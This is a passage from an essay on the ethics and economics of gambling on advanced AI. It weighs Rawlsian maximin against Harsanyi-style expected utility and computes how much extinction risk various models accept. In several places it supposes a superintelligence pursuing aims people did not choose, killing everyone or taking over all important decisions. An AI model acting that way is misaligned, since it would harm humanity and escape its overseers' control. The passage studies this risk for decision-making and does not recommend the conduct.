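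Rawls could also hide from the parties how many people occupy each position, so that they could not calculate an average. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, notes that neither of Harsanyi's two arguments would then reach its conclusion. But it is hard to see why fairness should require hiding these numbers, since a party who learns that one person in three is poor, but not whether she is that person, still cannot favour herself.

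A more technical difficulty is that the probabilities and the utilities are hard to tell apart. Hammond, in *Extending the Original Position*, revisits the economist Prasanta Pattanaik's critique of treating personal identity as a risk, and connects it with the problem of scaling utilities that depend on who one is. In the three-person example, a party who keeps equal chances but triples the worst-off person's unit of welfare gets 15 + 5 + 5 = 25 for X and 6 + 8 + 9 = 23 for Y. These totals are five times the expected utilities of 5 and 4.6 for the party who thought she had a 0.6 chance of being that person, so the two parties make the same choices. Equal chances therefore ensure equal treatment only if the party has put everyone's utility on a fair common scale. Hammond proposes letting the chooser also pick the probability of becoming each person, and he derives a unique measure of social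 welfare from these choices.

### Whether utility measures welfare

Policy X has the higher average utility, but policy Y has the higher average welfare, so a utilitarian who adds up welfare would choose Y. Harsanyi's utilities describe choices among lotteries and need not measure how well off people are. So even if Harsanyi is right about what the parties would choose, he may not have shown that they would choose utilitarianism. Amartya Sen raised this objection in the 1970s, and John Weymark later developed it.

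Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, report that Sen described Harsanyi's results as "representation theorems" with little ethical import. A representation theorem shows that a ranking can be written in a certain form, but the same ranking can often be written in other forms too. The cautious party's ranking of X and Y can be written as an average of −1/w or as the harmonic mean of welfare (the number of people divided by the sum of 1/w), which is 5 for X and about 4.1 for Y. She picks X either way, but nobody would call a person who maximizes the harmonic mean of welfare a utilitarian.

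Rawls made the related complaint that these utilities reflect people's attitudes to gambling and that such attitudes have no moral significance. Harsanyi thought this misinterpreted the utilities. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, his utility for $1,000 must be at least a thousand times his utility for $5. Harsanyi's explanation is that the man badly needs a large sum and hardly minds losing a small one. In the same way, a person whose utility is −1/w gains 0.3 when her welfare rises from 2 to 5 and only about 0.09 when it rises from 5 to 9. Harsanyi would say the first improvement matters more than three times as much to her. If so, the welfare numbers in the example mismeasure how well off she is, and X really is better on average.

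Harsanyi's answer to Rawls is fair, since someone's willingness to take risks for something is often good evidence of how much she wants it. But two people might value every outcome equally and still differ in how they feel about taking chances. Harsanyi's scale would record that as a difference in how much they value the outcomes.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that Harsanyi needs an extra premise. One candidate is Bernoulli's Hypothesis, that one prospect is at least as good for someone as another if and only if its expected welfare is at least as great. If this is true, utility rises in a straight line with welfare, and adding up utilities ranks outcomes exactly as adding up welfare does. If people should instead be cautious about risks to their welfare, adding up utilities gives prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. For example,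 if utility is the square root of welfare, two people with 5 each have a higher total utility (about 4.5) than one person with 10 and one with 0 (about 3.2), although the total welfare is the same. Harsanyi has at least shown that whoever accepts his premises must be as cautious about inequality between people as she thinks a single person should be about risks to her own welfare.

Bernoulli's Hypothesis is hard to believe at first, because it implies that someone with a good life should be indifferent to a coin toss that would either double its value or destroy it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer two ways to support it. The first is that Harsanyi's premises, together with impartiality, imply that everyone ought to have the same attitude to risks to their welfare. If there must be a single correct attitude, neutrality is a natural candidate because it is symmetrical. The second, due to John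 Broome, is that welfare has no definite amounts until we define them, just as we have to decide whether a box "twice the size" of another has twice the volume or twice the height. We could decide to measure differences in welfare by people's choices among lotteries, which would make Bernoulli's Hypothesis true by definition. Harsanyi's conclusion could then be called utilitarianism, but a critic can adopt a different definition.

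One such alternative adds up the welfare in each year of a life, as Bostrom's simplest model does, and so rules out diminishing returns to a longer life. The dispute over whether to call Harsanyi's result utilitarian does not affect what the parties choose.

Fleurbaey and Mongin also give a formal reply to Sen, following a hint of his own. They assume a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk, based on the sum of individual utilities. Then they prove that any observer who meets the conditions of the aggregation theorem must evaluate social states by a weighted version of that sum. This helps someone who already thinks that sums of welfare make sense, but it gives no reason to accept them in the first place, and it leaves the weights unsettled.

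### Losses that no gain can offset

Rawls also objected that utilitarians wrongly extend to society a principle of choice that suits one person. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed on how to measure welfare. One person can sensibly accept a bad year for the sake of good ones, because she will enjoy the good ones herself. But the person left with 2 under Y gets nothing from the other two having 8 and 9. Chung asks why the better-off cannot make the same complaint about X, which holds them to 5. Rawls answers that they owe their advantages to everyone's cooperation and had no prior claim to them.

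The objection applies to the decision to take the risk, because people with few years left have the most to gain from it and healthy young people have the most to lose. It does not apply to extinction itself, which would leave nobody with gains that came from others' losses.

Daskal thinks that Sen's objection may well succeed against Harsanyi but does not address his central disagreement with Rawls, which is about continuity. Someone who rejects continuity might hold that losing one's basic liberties is so much worse than being poor that no increase in income could justify even a tiny risk of it. Daskal doubts that many values are like this. A person with a headache would not take a remedy that seriously threatened her life plans, but he thinks taking it makes sense once the risk is small enough, and people who take ibuprofen act as if they agree. He concludes that denying continuity would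 not save the difference principle, though it might support part of Rawls's principle of basic liberties.

Someone who thinks extinction is so bad that no benefit could justify any increase in its probability would still not follow maximin. She would choose the option with the lowest probability of extinction and consider other benefits only to break ties. People who forgo advanced AI remain exposed to pandemics and wars, so she would have to estimate which option makes extinction more likely.

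## Rawls's three conditions applied to a risk of human extinction

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner took Rawls's three conditions, which Rawls had set out to explain an imaginary choice, and applied them to real ones. He was defending the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious threat before scientists are certain of it. Critics had objected that the principle is empty, because someone can always imagine a disaster that might follow from any activity. Gardiner responded by restricting it, arguing that people should follow maximin when they lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and would face unacceptable outcomes if they chose otherwise. According to *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024), he called the result the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle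 and regarded climate change as a paradigm case for it.

Gardiner also required the feared outcome to be realistic. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, notes that all scholars of precaution seem to accept some limit of this kind. Without one, the fear that 5G phone networks will ruin people's health would justify banning them, because the imagined harm is enormous. Hopster accepts that once a threat is credible, people need less evidence to act against a greater catastrophe, but he holds that no amount of imagined harm can make up for a lack of credible evidence.

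Some philosophers doubt that Gardiner found the core of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to his article, describes several practices in navigation that fit our intuitions better and can't be ranked from weak to strong. Gardiner's conditions could still give a good reason to follow maximin in some cases, even if people are cautious in other ways elsewhere.

### Shue's climate argument and its critics

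The philosopher Henry Shue used similar reasoning about climate policy in *Mitigation gambles* (2018). Nobody knows how likely it is that cutting emissions slowly rather than ambitiously would cause a catastrophe, but the catastrophe could be irreversible, and Shue thinks that people today can bear the costs of the ambitious policy. He concludes that they must not take the risk. Rawls's party protects herself, whereas in Shue's case people alive now would save money by delaying and later generations might lose everything as a result. That makes the choice a moral one, and Shue argues that delay would exploit future generations.

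The gamble on advanced AI differs from Shue's case in who gains and how much. Shue describes the savings from slower cuts as relatively minor, while on Bostrom's figures people would gain 34 times as many years from successful AI as they have without it. Many of the people who might die are also those who might gain. Shue's charge of exploitation therefore fits the gamble less well, though it still applies to anyone exposed to the risk against her will who has little to gain.

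Steigleder and colleagues accept that the climate threat is serious but reject this way of arguing about it, which one of them had come close to using himself. First, Rawls's choice has one chooser, or several in exactly the same position, while climate policy involves many governments and groups with different and partly legitimate interests. Second, Rawls's options are well defined, but nobody knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system for the whole world would look like. Third, the supposedly safe option is also dangerous, because a badly planned transition could wreck economies and leave billions of people without enough energy to escape poverty.

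The same objections apply to the gamble. A company that gives up advanced AI does not secure F for anyone, because its competitors may carry on. "Forgoing advanced AI" could mean banning one kind of system for ten years or banning all large computing projects for ever, and the losses would differ. A worldwide ban might also require threats of force. These are serious problems for deriving a policy directly from the principle. They matter less for the question behind the veil, which is what people would accept if they could decide together and ensure that everyone complied. A judgement that everyone ought to give up a technology can be correct even if no single company can bring that about.

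### How little people know about the probability

Rawls stipulates that his parties do not know how likely they are to end up in any position. In real life, as Steigleder and colleagues point out, how much people know about the probabilities is an open question. Someone may not know exactly how much warming would set off an irreversible change and still have good grounds for thinking the change improbable under present conditions.

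Researchers have often estimated the risk from AI, but they do not always define it the same way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median estimate that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%. Another group of respondents gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. If a slight change of wording can double the answer, the estimates have little basis.

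In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The two groups' estimates barely converged after months of exchanging arguments, so the gap probably did not arise because one group was unaware of the other's evidence.

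Statements from 2025 range more widely. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, which covers more than extinction. In the same month, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Their claim and p in the gamble are both conditional on someone building superintelligence, whereas the survey and the tournament also allowed for the possibility that nobody would. A person who thinks superintelligence is unlikely to arrive this century could therefore give a low answer in the tournament and still think p is high.

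Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident because they have records of many similar cases, and physicists can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike because they have a well-tested theory. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither, so they rely on their own judgement.

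Rawls's condition covers probabilities that people can know only very insecurely, as well as complete ignorance. The extinction risk seems to be a good example of such a probability, since estimates range from below 1% to nearly 100%. People are not completely ignorant of it, as Rawls's parties are of their place in society. The estimates rest on reasons that people can examine, such as how well developers can control present systems, and better evidence should change them.

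Hopster describes an unresolved question about whether precaution applies when a probability has weak support. For example, a climate model might give an 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, but the model itself may be wrong. Some defenders of precaution would apply their principle only if there were no probability at all, while others would also apply it here. Hopster recommends weighing costs and benefits where the evidence is clear, and precaution where the evidence is unclear and the possible harm is real. On that view, risking extinction for the benefits of advanced AI is a candidate for precaution, provided that extinction from AI is a real possibility.

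Whether the likelihood of extinction is significant depends on the standard. Shue proposed that a likelihood can be significant even without a number, if people understand how the loss would come about and the conditions for it are building up. Climate change easily meets this standard, since physicists know how greenhouse gases trap heat and can measure their concentration. For AI, the conditions are building up in the sense that systems are becoming more capable, but experts disagree about the proposed mechanism, usually that a system more capable than people would pursue aims they did not choose. Someone who finds this mechanism as doubtful as the alleged harm from 5G could refuse to count extinction at all. That position would be hard to defend, given how many AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more.

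How much the uncertainty matters also depends on the person's values. The woman who values 40 certain years exactly as much as a 90% chance of 1,400 years has a break-even risk of 10%. She should develop AI if she believes the median researcher's estimate of 5%, but not if she believes the risk is 25%. Without a way of combining the estimates or a rule for unknown probabilities, she can't tell which to do. Someone whose break-even risk was lower than every credible estimate would make the same choice whichever estimate she believed, so uncertainty about the probabilities would give her no reason to abandon expected utility for maximin.

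### Whether life without advanced AI is good enough

Rawls thought the parties could be content with the minimum because by "the minimum" he meant the position of the worst-off people in a just society. Not everyone alive today has that minimum. Steigleder and colleagues report that nearly 700 million people, 8.9% of the world's population, were undernourished in 2019. For them, F means living out a life that Rawls would not have called satisfactory.

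A defender of maximin can reply that rich countries could help the poor without advanced AI. They could pay for food, clinics and schools now, without risking human extinction, and a just society would already have done so. This is a good reason to include redistribution among the options. But the parties have to compare what would actually happen under each option, and the poor have waited a long time for this kind of help. Steigleder and colleagues doubt that it would work even if it came, arguing that if money transfers could end global poverty, they would probably have done so already. A party who might turn out to be undernourished would want to know how likely redistribution is before accepting it as a substitute for advanced AI.

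The dying raise a harder problem, because redistributing existing goods would not keep most of them alive. One could reply that we should judge people's whole lives, not just the time they have left. A woman who dies at 85 has had most of what people have hoped for, so her life as a whole is satisfactory even if she has only a week left. This fits Rawls's concern with people's prospects over a complete life. It also makes the case for the gamble less urgent, since the very old no longer count as the worst off. But the worst off are then children who die of incurable diseases at three or four, and their minimum is unsatisfactory even when judged over a whole life.

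Even people with good lives may want much more. Rawls could say that a citizen with secure liberties and a decent income has little need for a larger one, because extra money eventually benefits her less and less. Extra years of life may follow the same pattern. Someone who wants little beyond 40 more years meets Rawls's condition, but someone who would give up a great deal for 400 does not. The parties can't assume they are the first kind of person, because the veil hides what they want from life.

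The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a position between Rawls and Harsanyi. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to leave people worse off. He allows that it may make sense when officials cannot assign probabilities and the worst case is a catastrophe, but thinks it is much harder to defend if removing the danger means giving up very large gains. He adds that some new technologies offer an unknown chance of a "miracle", the opposite of a worst case. Bostrom describes advanced AI as offering both a possible miracle and a possible catastrophe. Officials who take the catastrophe into account without knowing its probability should, to be consistent, do the same for the miracle.

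Precaution therefore seems better suited to climate change, as Shue describes it, than to the gamble. Hopster's version of the principle includes a proportionality rule from the philosopher Daniel Steel, that the cure should not be worse than the disease. If forgoing AI means losing an average of 1,360 years of life per person, the precaution requires a large sacrifice. Opponents of AI can contest that figure. If AI adds only ten healthy years to an ordinary life, S is 50 instead of 1,400, and Rawls's second condition is much closer to holding.

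### When both options could end in extinction

The remaining condition is that the options rejected under maximin have outcomes people could hardly accept. Extinction is such an outcome, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also cause it in a world without advanced AI. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, both well above the same group's estimate for AI alone.

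Once forgoing AI has some chance of ending in extinction, its worst outcome is 0, the same as the worst outcome of developing it. A person who follows maximin is then indifferent between them, whatever the value of p. She would be as willing to accept a 90% chance of extinction with AI as a 1% chance without it. There is a standard way to break such ties, which Rawls mentions for his difference principle: if the worst outcomes are equal, compare the next worst. Using the average figures, the comparison looks like this:

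| | Worst outcome | Next worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forgo advanced AI | Extinction: 0 years | Ordinary lives: 40 years |
| Develop it | Extinction: 0 years | Success: 1,400 years |

With this tie-breaker, she develops AI. The rule seemed to forbid the gamble at any p above zero but now recommends it at any p below one, because an asteroid might cause extinction even without AI.

Gardiner's limit to realistic outcomes helps with the asteroid. If people may ignore anything less likely than, say, one in a thousand, then a large asteroid this century does not count and the worst outcome of forgoing AI is 40 years again. Nuclear war and pandemics are more difficult. Suppose they have slightly less than a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone, and that p is 2%. The person who follows maximin rejects AI. Then new evidence raises the risk from pandemics just above the threshold. The worst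 outcomes are now equal and she develops AI, although its own risk has not changed. Hopster argues that such thresholds are not arbitrary, because a vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side. That is a reasonable defence when deciding whether a threat deserves attention, but here the decision depends on exactly where the boundary lies, which nobody can say.

Someone who chooses the option with the lower probability of extinction avoids this problem. Suppose forgoing AI leaves a 1% chance of extinction this century, and AI, if it succeeds, removes that risk. She should then develop AI if p is below 1% and forgo it if p is above 1%. But she needs to estimate p to do this, and maximin was meant for people who cannot estimate it.

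Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that this approach also conflicts with other plausible norms. He gives slowing AI research as an example of a choice under severe uncertainty, since it might help prevent extinction or might delay great improvements in millions of lives. Building on work by the philosopher Martin Peterson, he examines a precautionary principle with two parts. If one option is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, people must not choose it. If both are equally likely to, people may choose either. Now compare two ways of developing AI, with invented numbers:

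| | 5% | 60% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | Everyone dies | 1,400 years | 100 years |
| Programme 2 | Everyone dies | 100 years | 1,400 years |

Both programmes have the same chance of killing everyone, so the principle permits either. But any sensible person would choose Programme 1, since it is more likely to lead to the better of the two good outcomes. Stewart proves that the conflict remains even if people can compare only some probabilities or cannot rank all the outcomes, so this form of the principle has the same problem under deep uncertainty. Its defenders can drop the second part and use other benefits to break ties. However, Stewart, again following Peterson, finds that a version without that part conflicts with an axiom related to Harsanyi's continuity axiom. People who want to keep the principle may therefore have to accept that no gain, however large, could make up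 for a slightly higher chance of catastrophe.

Climate ethics also offers a choice between two dangerous options. As Steigleder and colleagues explain, the philosopher Eugen Pissarskoi argued in 2019 that a target often thought fairly safe, a concentration of greenhouse gases equivalent to 560 parts per million of carbon dioxide, could lead to anything from 1°C to 11°C of warming. To rule out catastrophe, the world would have to return to the preindustrial level of 280 parts per million. But removing that much carbon from the air would need so much land and water that it could cause hunger, conflict and even nuclear war. Pissarskoi thought nobody could assign probabilities to either disaster, so he compared how well people could control them. He preferred the lower target because, he argued, people can still intervene in a social crisis after it begins, but cannot stop certain natural processes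 once they start.

Pissarskoi's test seems to favour forgoing AI. Governments can negotiate during a nuclear crisis and contain an epidemic, and they could also reverse a decision to forgo AI. Few people expect that humans could regain control if a superintelligence set out to kill everyone. Steigleder and colleagues object that Pissarskoi is too confident about social events, which may be harder to manage than a sudden rise in temperature. His test also depends on likelihoods, because calling a disaster controllable means that people would probably succeed in stopping it.

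### Agreements that nobody survives to keep

Some climate ethicists consider the strains of commitment a stronger reason for precaution than maximin. The survivors of a climate catastrophe would have to live with the results of an agreement that let earlier generations burn as much fossil fuel as they liked, and it is hard to see how anyone could sincerely promise to accept that.

Extinction would leave nobody to keep such a promise, but it would be strange if that made it easier to agree to than serfdom. If a principle allowed a society to kill a few people painlessly in their sleep for everyone else's benefit, the victims would never have to live with their loss. A party behind the veil would still have a strong reason to reject the principle, because she might be one of them. Her reason is how much she could lose, which comparing outcomes by their utility already takes into account. For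 extinction itself, then, the strains of commitment add nothing to that comparison.

They do matter for failures that people survive. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction and permanent loss of power in the same question, but the difference matters here. Suppose a small group used AI to rule everyone else and no rebellion could ever succeed. This is close to the serfdom Rawls feared, except that it might never end. The simple notation for the gamble doesn't include such an outcome, and some people would put its value below 0. If its value is below 0, a person who follows maximin again has a reason to forgo AI, as long as she thinks tyranny without AI would be less bad, perhaps because human dictators grow old and their armies sometimes change sides.

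### Principles and single policies

Rawls's reply to Harsanyi, that the parties are meant to choose principles for a whole society, does not seem to rule out these applications, because Gardiner does not need the parties. The three conditions do not mention justice, and Rawls took them from an economist. If they describe situations in which it is sensible to follow maximin, they should do so for a single policy as well. But without the original position, Gardiner loses its claim to fairness. A person who sensibly avoids a bad outcome for herself has not yet shown that others should give up a cure for her sake, so Shue needs his separate argument about exploitation.

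The parties also have to consider how often their society will apply the principle they choose. Suppose they adopt a rule that allows any technology with large enough benefits and an extinction risk of at most 1%. If their society uses this rule to allow 50 technologies, each with an independent 1% risk, the chance that one of them kills everyone is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A party who would accept one such risk might reasonably reject the rule.

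Applying strict precaution repeatedly also counts against it. Fossil fuels caused the climate risks that worry Gardiner and Shue, but they also helped to end regular famines, as Steigleder and colleagues stress. About two thirds of the world's people were undernourished in 1950, and fertilisers made with natural gas are part of the reason the share is now much smaller. If people in 1800 had known there was a realistic chance of climate catastrophe and had followed maximin, they would have had to give up industrialisation, and a party who does not know her generation could turn out to be someone who would have starved as a result.

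Treating AI as a single policy does not entirely avoid the problem of repetition, because developers would presumably launch many advanced systems over the years, each more capable than the last. If ten of them each carried an independent 1% risk of extinction, the total risk would be almost 10%, and the parties would need to use that total as p when deciding whether to start.

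## How much extinction risk expected utility accepts

A party who follows expected utility prefers the gamble to an ordinary life if

(1 − p) × S > F

which is the same as

p < 1 − F/S

The right-hand side is her break-even risk, and it depends only on the ratio of F to S. If success is twice as good as an ordinary life, she accepts any risk below 50%. If success is only 1% better, she accepts any risk below about 1%. People who have put numbers into this formula or close relatives of it all use expected utility, but their limits range from well under 1% to 97%, so they must disagree about F and S.

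### Years of life

On Bostrom's figures, F/S is 40/1,400, or just under 3%, so the break-even risk is about 97%. A party should then accept even a 96% chance that everyone dies, because a 4% chance of 1,400 years gives her 56 expected years, compared with 40 without AI.

That limit comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If AI cured many diseases but did nothing about ageing, and people gained 20 years on average, S would be 60 and the limit would fall to 33%. People of different ages would also disagree more. A 20-year-old woman with 60 years left would have 80 with AI, so her limit would be 25%. An 80-year-old man with 8 years left would have 28, so his would be 71%. If both could expect 1,400 years with AI, their limits would be 96% and 99%, and behind the veil it would hardly matter which of them one turned out to be.

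Bostrom also allows for people who value each extra year less than the one before. He does this by raising the number of years to a power below 1. His main case uses 0.74, based on studies in health economics, which gives a curvature of 0.26 (1 minus the power). Forty years then have a utility of about 15 and 1,400 years about 213, so the highest acceptable extinction risk falls only to 93%.

A curvature of 0.26 may be too low. Bostrom remarks that few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Someone with his curve would refuse that toss but would accept a 39% chance of dying today in return for 80 more years instead of 40, which still looks reckless. The woman described earlier, who values 40 certain years as much as a 90% chance of 1,400, has a curvature of about 0.97 and would accept only about a 2% risk of death to double her remaining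 years. The health economists studied ordinary lifespans, so their estimates are of little help in judging how much anyone would value a thousandth year of life.

Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that a life is more or less complete at seventy. For them, extra centuries add very little to S. Bostrom suspects that people drawn to this view are really thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age, which successful AI might remove. He cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged eighty and over how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would want 1,000 more years nearly as much as they want the next one.

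Impatience lowers the limit much more than a curvature of 0.26 does. This kind of impatience, which economists call pure time preference, means caring less about a good year simply because it is further away. At a rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as the coming year. Forty remaining years are then worth about 18 years of present life, and 1,400 are worth only about 33, which gives a limit of 44%. A party might reject this kind of impatience because a good year is just as good when it comes later.

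| Assumption | F | S | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| AI adds only 20 years | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Curvature of 0.26 | 15.3 | 213 | 93% |
| 3% time preference | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% |
| 3% time preference, and years after success are twice as good | 18.2 | 65.1 | 72% |

S is also an average, and the veil hides who would get the benefits. Suppose that only one person in ten received the treatment and lived 1,400 years, while everyone else lived the usual 40. The average would be 176 years, and someone who counted every year equally would still accept a risk of up to 77%. But for the cautious woman, ordinary life has a utility of 0.9, so success would now have an expected utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, and her break-even risk would fall from 10% to about 1%. How widely people would share the benefits can matter as much to a cautious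 party as the size of the benefits.

If failure meant a permanent tyranny with a negative value D, the break-even risk would become (S − F)/(S − D). If the tyranny were as bad as success is good, D would be −1,400 and the 97% limit would fall to 49%. Bostrom also considers that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some or all people alive, which would raise the acceptable chance of building one.

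### Wealth, and why its value has a ceiling

AI might make people much richer without making them live much longer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction this would justify. Jones, an economist at Stanford, measures a person's consumption, c, as a multiple of what the average American consumes today, which is about $40,000 a year. He sets the utility of death at 0 and compares several ways in which utility might rise with consumption:

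| Curvature | Utility of a year of life | Utility today (c = 1) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 6 | None |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6 | 6.5 |

The value of 6 comes from estimates of what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Economists commonly infer from these estimates that the life of a forty-year-old American with 40 years left is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 a year, which is about six times a year's consumption. Jones chooses the constants in the formulas so that each formula gives a value of 6 today.

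The second formula is the function −1/w from the example of three people and two policies, with 7 added. As a person gets richer, 1/c shrinks towards 0, so her utility approaches 7 but never reaches it. If her utility is already 6 per year, even unlimited wealth can raise it by only a sixth. With F = 6 and S at most 7, her break-even risk is at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. With the third formula it is at most 1 − 6/6.5, or about 8%. The first formula has no upper limit, so a millionfold rise in consumption would bring her utility to almost 20, and she would accept a 70% risk of extinction to get it.

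In Jones's first model, society chooses how long to run the AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1% and chose a very fast growth rate to be generous to AI. Another year is worth the risk until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 1% of that value equals the 10% gain. With logarithmic utility, people reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run about a one in three risk of extinction. With a curvature of 2 they stop after 4.5 years and a total risk of 4%, and with a curvature of 3 after 2.4 years and 2%. If the annual risk is 2%, the stopping point falls to five times a year's consumption. A year of life is already worth six times, so they should not start under any of the three formulas.

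In his second model everyone faces a single risk at the start, as in the gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones finds the highest risk that society should accept in each of four cases:

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
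| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The limits for infinite consumption are lower than 14% and 8% because people would also get richer without AI. At 2% growth a year, their consumption would double every 35 years, so they would approach the ceiling anyway, and AI would only get them there sooner.

Longer life raises the limits because its utility has no ceiling in this model. If a year of life has a utility of 6, a second year adds another 6, while doubling consumption adds only 0.5 with a curvature of 2. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. After Jones's discounting of 1% a year, this makes the future worth a third more, which alone would justify a 25% risk. If AI reduced the annual death rate to Bostrom's 0.07%, Jones's formula would give a limit of about 50% with a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption. Most of the gap between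 Jones's low limits and Bostrom's 97% therefore comes from how much longer people would live and how heavily they discount the later years.

Jones prefers the higher curvatures. Logarithmic utility implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing, and many economists use a curvature above 1 for other reasons. For anyone who agrees with him and expects AI to bring only wealth, the estimates of p described earlier are close to the highest acceptable risk. The median researcher's estimate of 5% is almost equal to Jones's limit of 4.9%, so a small error in either number could reverse the decision.

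Jones's figures describe the average American, but a party behind the veil might be much poorer. With the second formula, a person who consumes $10,000 a year has a utility of 3 and would accept a risk of up to 57% for unlimited wealth, while someone who consumes $80,000 would accept only 7%. If half the population had $40,000 and half had $10,000, a party with an equal chance of being anyone would have an expected utility of 4.5 without AI, and her limit would be 36%, provided that AI made everyone rich. Jones also points out that poor people have more reason than rich people to take the gamble. But the formula fails for the very poor, because it gives a negative utility to anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year. This implies that they would be better off dead, although a great many people live on less than that and want to go on living. A function that treated their lives as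 worth living would give a lower limit than 57% for someone at $10,000, but nobody has good data on how much lower.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much lower limits. ("P(doom)" is a common name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster.) In their model, a planner acting for all of humanity compares two futures. In one, people keep control and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over all important decisions. If its goals match human interests, consumption grows by perhaps 30% a year, and if they don't, everyone dies at once. With a time preference of 3% and logarithmic utility, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 45%. The limit falls to 0.28% with a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and to about one in 90,000 with a curvature of 2.

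In another case, everyone is certain to die, but only some years after AI takes over. The planner with logarithmic utility would accept this if extinction came at least 42 years after the takeover, and the planner with a curvature of 1.5 only if it came at least 196 years after.

The 0.28% depends on an assumption about how far people today live above subsistence. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and they give a person at that minimum the same utility as a dead one. Their results follow only if present consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum, which would be realistic only if someone could live on about a dollar a year. That assumption puts people today within half a percent of the ceiling on utility, so even enormous growth can add almost nothing. It also implies that a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption,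 compared with Jones's six. If we repeat the calculation with present consumption at 16 times the minimum, which makes a year of life worth six years of consumption, the planner with a curvature of 1.5 accepts a risk of about 16%. The 0.28% is therefore weak evidence that a cautious party should reject nearly all extinction risk.

Their finding about what people should pay for safety is more convincing. They calculate that a planner with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With 30% annual growth, consumption would return to its present level in about seven years. The same planner would accept a 45% risk if there were no way to reduce it. So a party with a break-even risk of 45% could still insist on a great deal of safety research before anyone takes the risk.

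They add that a few company heads or politicians may make the real decision, and that such people seem far more willing than most to risk extinction. The outcome would then depend on who happens to be in charge, which the veil is meant to prevent.

### Waiting for a lower risk

So far the choice has been between developing AI now and never developing it, but the public dispute is mostly about delay. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an international ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long wait. If safety research lowers p over time, a party can compare the risk today with the risk in a year or in ten years.

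Bostrom models this by giving everyone a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before AI arrives, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life, and a 0.07% chance afterwards. The risk of extinction from AI falls by a fixed percentage each year. Call the two annual death rates m₀ and m₁, and call the rate at which the extinction risk falls r. A party who wants the longest expected life should wait until p has fallen to

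(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

and then launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. At that point, waiting another year would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, which is worth 27 years of expected life. But there would also be a 2.5% chance of dying during the year and missing an 81% chance of 1,400 years, a loss of about 28 years. The year she would live while waiting makes up the difference.

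The formula gives these waiting times for different starting risks:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
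| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People should wait longest when safety improves at a moderate or slow pace. If it improves very fast, a short wait gives them most of the benefit, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting gains them little.

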